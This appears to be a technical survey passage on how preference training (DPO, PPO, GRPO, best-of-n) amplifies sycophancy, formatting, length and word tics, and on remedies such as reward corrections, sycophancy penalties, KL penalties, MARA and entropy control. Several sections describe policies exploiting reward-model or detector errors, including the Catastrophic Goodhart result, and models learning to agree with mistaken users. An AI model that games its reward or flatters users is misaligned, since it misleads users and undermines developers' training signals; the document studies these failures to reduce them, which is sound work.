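Preference training affects sycophancy less consistently than it affects format. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how much models agreed with users' opinions on subjects such as philosophy and politics. DPO raised this measure by 7.2 percentage points in Tülu 3 but only 2.2 in OLMo 3. Another preference method left it unchanged in SmolLM3. The largest increase in OLMo 3, 11.7 points, came from a later stage that used checkable rewards instead of preferences. The same method can therefore have quite different effects, but we can't use these figures to rank the methods because the models differ in data and earlier training.

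*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards from an AI judge. The researchers selected values that were likely to make the judge favor agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and wrote grading instructions that either emphasized or suppressed each one. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was only 2.95 points higher with the emphasized values. Randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. So a reward that tends to favor agreement does not necessarily make a model always agree, at least within 1,000 steps.

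Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO on the same collection of survey questions in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They varied the share of training answers that matched the majority view of one of two groups, such as Democrats or Republicans. On questions covered by the training data, all three base models became more one-sided than the data when they answered directly, even after supervised fine-tuning alone. The effect was weakest when training ended with GRPO and stronger when it ended with DPO.

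This is the opposite of the format study's result, where online methods had the stronger effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO loses its training signal once most samples give the same answer. The task offered at most five options per question, so samples would agree far more often than they do in open-ended chat.

When a model with a one-sided opinion was trained further on a balanced mixture, supervised fine-tuning removed the opinion, but DPO left most of it in place. The formula for the best policy predicts this DPO result when the answers are equally rewarded.

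### The method or how hard it ran?

Comparing methods at unequal KL divergence can make a difference in optimization strength look like a difference in method. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL penalty for PPO on WebGPT, the average answer was 120 tokens long instead of 230, with the same algorithm and reward model. But on the other two datasets, the stronger penalty barely changed the length.

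Using the same β for each method does not solve the problem. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) tried the same four β values with DPO and GRPO on a task that required a strict output format. DPO failed at low β, while GRPO kept to the format. GRPO's reward penalized every malformed sample, so the two methods faced different pressures even at the same β. Best-of-n has no β, but Lambert notes that one can still measure its KL distance from another policy. With 256 samples, the bound given earlier limits that distance to 4.5 nats.

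Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence is better, but still imperfect. Lamparth and colleagues point out that longer answers accumulate more divergence, so limiting KL partly limits length. Yet Park and colleagues found only a weak relation between KL and length across their DPO runs. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the usual KL penalty with an entropy bonus. Its 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at KL values that a smaller and a larger model had reached without immediately collapsing.

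Two policies at the same KL divergence can also differ greatly in how often they use a format, since raising the share of answers with bold type from 0.37% to 26.9% requires only about 0.9 nats of divergence.

The theory gives some reason to expect the methods to behave similarly at equal strength. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared best-of-n with an idealized version of KL-regularized training, which reweights existing samples by their reward instead of updating a model. With both methods, the gold reward grew in the same way with the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. This result covers reward but not individual features, and it leaves out the effects of learning dynamics.

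Current evidence suggests that optimization strength and the reward model explain much of the difference between methods, but probably not all of it. Best-of-n has a hard limit set by n, and fresh samples can help a policy keep exploiting a bias. An experiment that measured features at matched KL could separate these effects. The format study measured features without matching KL, while Tang and colleagues matched KL but measured only quality.

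The table shows the main measurements. The format figures come from Zhang and colleagues, the keyword figures from Hahm and colleagues, and the length figures from Singhal and colleagues (PPO) and Park and colleagues (DPO). The rise in log odds adjusts for different starting frequencies, but the studies also differ in their models and rewards.

| Method | Feature | Before | After | Rise in log odds | Optimization strength |
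|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Bold type | 42.8% | 51.9% | 0.4 | n = 256, at most 4.5 nats |
| Best-of-n | Lists | 57.1% | 64.4% | 0.3 | n = 256, at most 4.5 nats |
| Offline DPO | Bold type | 0.37% | 4.2% | 2.5 | β = 0.1 |
| Offline DPO | Lists | 27.0% | 44.8% | 0.8 | β = 0.1 |
| Iterative DPO | Bold type | 0.37% | 26.9% | 4.6 | β = 0.1, three rounds |
| Iterative DPO | Lists | 27.0% | 55.6% | 1.2 | β = 0.1, three rounds |
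| PPO | Bold type | 0.37% | 22.7% | 4.4 | β = 0.01 at the start |
| PPO | Lists | 27.0% | 46.9% | 0.9 | β = 0.01 at the start |
| Best-of-n | Keyword | 20% | 60% | 1.8 | n = 16, at most 1.8 nats |
| PPO and DPO | Keyword | 19% | 100% | No finite value | Trained until the rate leveled off |
| PPO | Length, WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | Does not apply | β = 0.04 |
| PPO | Length, WebGPT | 100 tokens | 120 tokens | Does not apply | β = 0.12 |
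| DPO | Length, dialogue | Starting length | Nearly double | Does not apply | β = 0.1, first tenth of a pass |

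## What reduces the amplification, and at what cost?

A developer can intervene in the reward, the training objective, the learning algorithm, the data, or the way people use the finished model. Because frequency depends exponentially on reward, even a partial correction to the reward greatly reduces the amplification. The word in the earlier example starts in 2% of answers, has a reward gap of 0.5, and reaches 75% at β = 0.1. Halving the gap would lower that to 20%, and removing nine-tenths of it would lower it to 3.3%. But a correction can also create a reward gap for another feature.

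### Taking length out of the reward

The simplest correction for length subtracts a fixed amount of reward per token, which assumes that the bias grows linearly with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, instead trained a small network to learn the shape of the bias by predicting an ordinary reward model's score from the answer's length alone. They then trained the reward model further to predict the labelers' choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the network's predictions. They alternated between training the two models so that the network could pick up any remaining bias. Before the correction, scores rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens, more slowly up to 200, and showed no clear trend after that.

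With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on new pairs fell from 70.8% to 69.0%. Accuracy dropped from 80.1% to 71.2% on pairs where raters preferred the longer answer, and rose from 58.7% to 67.4% where they preferred the shorter one. The average answer chosen by best-of-8 shrank from 170 tokens to 146, and the average answer after DPO from 180 to 140. Length-adjusted win rates against the starting model rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. ODIN, an older method that gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality, shortened best-of-8 answers more, to 123 tokens, but barely shortened DPO answers.

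Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may not be entirely independent of length, which could explain some of the lost accuracy.

### When removing one bias feeds another

Lamparth and colleagues warn of reward bias substitution, in which removing one bias can redirect optimization to a correlated feature. They attribute this to two invariances, meaning changes to the reward that leave something else unchanged.

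Many different reward functions can fit the same preference comparisons. For example, if long answers are usually also confident, the comparisons may not show whether raters were rewarding length or confidence.

Scaling the rewards is equivalent to changing β, so doubling every reward makes optimization twice as strong but leaves all rankings unchanged. A correction that changes the scale of the rewards can therefore change the policy without changing the score on a benchmark that measures only rankings.

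Substitution can start with a length penalty. If the penalty is 4 points per 100 tokens, a ten-token caveat lowers the reward by 0.4 points. At β = 0.02, the best policy's odds of including the caveat would fall by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, unless the reward model scores answers with the caveat higher. The answers would then sound more confident, even though nobody rewarded confidence.

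Lamparth and colleagues used this β to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, with four runs at each penalty of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens. As the penalty rose, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but on TriviaQA, which requires written answers, it fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84% and predicted less reliably whether an answer was right. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

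This is good evidence that the penalty reduced accuracy. It is weaker evidence that optimization shifted to confidence, since stated confidence rose only slightly. Accuracy may also have fallen because shorter answers gave the model less room to reason.

The paper also proves that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even for an evaluator who knows the true reward. The proof fixes the test answers, the reward model and the correction, and varies only the reference policy. Every test score stays the same, but the corrected reward improves some policies and harms others. To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to optimize against the corrected reward, at least with best-of-n, and measure the quality of the resulting answers and their other features.

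Lamparth and colleagues found this kind of hidden failure when they retested the calibration method of Huang and colleagues. Across five reward models, calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when all AlpacaEval prompts were pooled. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, four of the five models favored shorter answers after calibration. On grade-school math, all five favored longer answers, and the accuracy of best-of-n with one of them fell by 3.6 points.

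None of the 30 published corrections in the paper's survey came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. The paper recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing with two or more unrelated reference policies. Sycophancy is included because it can be linked to length. In 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

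### The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising

Shapira and colleagues calculate how large a penalty on agreement needs to be. As explained earlier, optimization multiplies the odds of agreeing with a mistaken user by m₁/m₀, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among the reference policy's agreeing and other answers. Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies m₁ by exp(−λ/β). Agreement keeps its original frequency if

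m₁ · exp( −λ/β ) = m₀

Solving for λ gives the smallest sufficient penalty:

λ = max( 0, β · ln( m₁ / m₀ ) )

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, agreement becomes rarer anyway and needs no penalty.

This penalty produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would aim for, among all policies that agree with the user no more often than the reference does. Because the penalty is equal for all agreeing answers, it changes how often the policy agrees but leaves the relative probabilities among agreeing answers, and among disagreeing answers, unchanged. This λ changes the agreement rate no more than is necessary to meet the limit set by the reference.

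If agreement simply adds Δ to the reward, the required penalty is Δ. In other cases, the required penalty can be very different from the average reward gap. Suppose corrections always earn 0, while 90% of agreeing answers earn 0 and 10% earn 1. The average gap is 0.1, but at β = 0.1 the required penalty is 0.77. A penalty of 0.1 would still let the odds of agreement grow about 800-fold.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the results might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that convey a false belief. It keeps agreement from rising on average, though agreement can still rise on some prompts. Neither penalty removes sycophancy that the reference policy already has.

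Both versions need a detector that can tell during training whether an answer endorses a false belief. The detector could be a language model judge, a small classifier, or a probe of the model's activations. The paper warns that the policy may exploit the detector's errors. If 20% of answers initially agree with the user, the reward gap is 0.5 and β is 0.1, agreement would rise to 97% without a penalty. With a penalty of 0.5 and a detector that misses one in ten agreeing answers, agreement would still rise to 80%, and the detector would miss most of the agreeing answers.

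The researchers did not train a model with their penalty. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. It remains untested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one would. The formula should be easier to apply to a pet word, since a text search can detect it, but the penalty would then also apply to the word "goblin" in a fairy tale, where it belongs.

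### A stronger KL penalty

Raising β weakens the effect of every reward gap, including unnoticed ones. In the earlier example, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the share of answers containing the word from 75% to 5.3%, but it also shrinks the gain in quality from ten standard deviations to two.

A KL penalty can also fail to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. A policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence by very occasionally giving an answer with an enormous score.

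If the reference policy's answers score above t with probability 1/t², they score above 1,000 once in a million attempts. A policy that scores above 1,000 once in a thousand attempts gains at least about 1 point of average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats from the reference. Scoring above a million once in a million attempts would gain at least as much with a divergence of 0.00001 nats. The policy's other answers stay the same, so users see almost no improvement. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, gaining 1 point this way would require a divergence of about 1 nat, however high the scores.

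The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring text raised one model's score only from 0.33 to 2.24, and the text it found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence. Capping the reward rules out this failure.

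Another, more encouraging theorem in the paper shows that the best policy's quality grows without bound as β approaches zero, if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. But this doesn't prevent tics, because the bonus for the word in the example is an error of this kind. At β = 0.05, quality is 20 standard deviations higher, and the word is in 99.8% of answers.

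### Keeping several good answers

Some methods change the objective to preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), which makes all answers above a reward threshold τ equally probable under the best policy. Among the sampled answers that pass the threshold, MARA takes the one most probable under the reference policy as an anchor, z. It then replaces the reward of every passing answer y with

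r(z) + β · ( ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y) )

Among answers that pass the threshold, rarer ones get a higher reward. This cancels π_ref(y) in the formula for the best policy, so every passing answer gets the same weight, π_ref(z) · exp( r(z)/β ). Answers below the threshold keep their original reward.

When asked to pick 1 or 2 at random, many models trained with MARA produced both numbers about equally often, while models from ordinary training nearly always produced just one. The benefit for creative questions was less clear. Qwen3-1.7B gave an average of 4.1 or 4.6 distinct answers with MARA, depending on the direction of the KL penalty, compared with 4.0 both before training and after GRPO. The standard errors were about 0.25, and a measure of variety in meaning did not improve. A reward model not used in training gave MARA scores of 1.45 and 1.60, compared with 1.32 for GRPO.

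Sinha and colleagues use inverse probability scaling, which divides an outcome's reward by its current probability. This cancels the extra updates that common outcomes receive. If no reward is negative and there is no KL penalty, the probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards:

pᵢ = rᵢ / ( r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K )

where K is the number of possible outcomes. The GRPO version estimates each probability by counting how often the outcome occurs in a group of rollouts. This is the method that found 44% to 90% of the valid puzzle solutions in the experiment described earlier. Its success on one kind of puzzle varied from 18% to 44% with the group size and the minimum probability the researchers allowed in the division.

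This method is poorly suited to ordinary chat. If all eight answers in a group are different, each has an estimated probability of 1/8, so the method multiplies every reward by 8. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then cancels the change. The method also needs rewards with a meaningful zero. Rewards of 3 and 1 lead to a split of 75% to 25%. Adding 10 to both makes no difference to a Bradley-Terry model but changes the split to 54% to 46%.

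Both methods preserve variety among high-reward answers, but they do not correct the reward. If a reward model overrates lists so much that only answers with lists pass MARA's threshold, the policy will favor answers that vary in content but all contain lists. Inverse probability scaling gives an outcome with an inflated reward too large a share of the probability.

MARA can still limit the effect of a small bonus, because reward differences above the threshold no longer matter. Suppose all answers start equally probable and the threshold is two standard deviations above average quality. About 7% of answers with the word from the example would pass, compared with 2% of the others, so the word would appear in about 6% of passing answers. But MARA can also make a feature more common even when it earns no reward. If ten equally good answers pass and only the rarest mentions a goblin, that answer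 ends up as probable as each of the other nine.

### Controlling entropy

Entropy control preserves alternatives among the rollouts so training can keep comparing them. A fixed entropy bonus is hard to tune because the right size changes during training, so Petrenko and colleagues continually adjust the strength of the control to keep entropy near its starting level. Their REPO method lowers the advantage of likely tokens and raises that of unlikely ones. ADAPO instead varies DAPO's cap on how much a token's probability can grow within a batch, moving it between 1.2 and 1.32 times the old probability.

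Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both from Cui and colleagues, target the few tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy. Clip-Cov skips some of their updates, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them.

REPO and ADAPO outperformed GRPO and DAPO, the baselines they build on, in competition mathematics and app-operating tasks. However, a simpler algorithm without explicit entropy control scored highest on the app-operating tasks. It used each batch only once and ran with a more precise number format.

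Jin and colleagues compared several methods by using each to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics problems. The last column gives the average score on a coding test and an instruction-following test, neither of which resembled the training data.

| Method | Final entropy (nats) | Math, single answers | Math, at least one of 64 | Other tasks, single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 21.1% |
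| GRPO, upper limit raised to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 18.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 19.5% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 19.2% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 18.0% |

All four alternatives to ordinary GRPO raised the chance that at least one of 64 answers was right. The accuracy of single answers changed little in mathematics but fell by about 2 to 3 points on other tasks.

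These experiments did not use preference rewards or track stylistic features. In theory, entropy control can even help a rare word spread. Suppose a model chooses between "goblin", at 2%, and "problem", at 98%, and the objective includes an entropy bonus with the same weight as the KL penalty. If the two words earn equal reward, the best policy raises "goblin" to 12.5%. With a reward gap of 0.5 in favor of "goblin" and β = 0.1, it reaches 64%, compared with 75% without the bonus. Entropy control therefore makes it harder for a feature to take over completely, but it does not remove the reason the feature spreads.

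### Data, audits and prompts

Filtering, which OpenAI used against creature words, works only on known habits. Other methods favor variety and don't need a list of unwanted features. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes two of them: DivPO, which favors rare but high-quality answers when choosing training data, and Spectrum Tuning, which trains on many valid outputs. However, selecting for rarity could also favor rare tics.

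A developer can look for problematic features before training by scoring otherwise identical answers with and without each one. The average difference estimates Δ, and dividing it by β predicts the rise in log odds under the best policy. Dividing by a small β also magnifies any error in Δ. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 across pairs, 100 pairs are enough to estimate Δ to within about 0.1. At β = 0.1, the predicted odds could still be off by a factor of 2.7 in either direction.

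An audit covers only the features that someone thought to test. Comparing word and format counts in the rollouts with those from the reference policy can reveal others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises watching entropy, the share of distinct word sequences and the spread of rewards, and treats a simultaneous fall in all three as a sign of collapse. A single word could become common without causing such a fall.

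Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues introduced as a remedy for typicality bias, requires no training. The user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly, and more capable models benefited more. The researchers report no loss of factual accuracy or safety. The main drawback is that the model has to write several answers for each one used.

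Much of Verbalized Sampling's benefit may come from asking for a list, though neither approach necessarily removes a tic. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request to list all answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.4% of the possibilities with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.8% with GPT-4o, while Verbalized Sampling covered 89.3% and 77.6%. When the plain request was also a system prompt, it covered only 83.0% and 76.3%, so the wording and placement of the request matter too.

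### Which remedy fits which cause

Scoring the same answer with and without a feature, and asking people to compare the two versions, helps to identify why the feature spread.

| Finding | Likely cause | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The feature raises the score, but people do not prefer it | Reward model error | Correct the reward or penalize the feature, then check other features in the trained policy |
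| The feature raises the score, and people slightly prefer it | A real preference that training exaggerates | A larger β, or a penalty that aims for a chosen frequency |
| The feature does not raise the score, but answers with it score higher on average | The feature accompanies something else that earns reward | A penalty based on m₁/m₀, which includes such associations |
| Equally good alternatives disappear | Sampling, or tiny differences that GRPO enlarges | Entropy control, MARA, inverse probability scaling, or GRPO without the division |
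| The feature was already common before this stage | Fine-tuning data or an older model's answers | Filtering and retraining; a larger β would preserve the habit |
| The feature appears on prompts where it earned no reward | Weights shared across prompts | A KL penalty on those prompts, or inoculation prompting during fine-tuning |

More preference data will not fix an exaggerated preference. Skobelev and colleagues point out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve raters' bias toward typical answers. A developer can instead choose how common the feature should be. In the earlier example of lists that win 60% of comparisons, subtracting 0.365 from their reward would reduce their share of answers from 98% to 60% at β = 0.1. To find out whether 60% is the right target, the developer would have to ask users how often they want lists.
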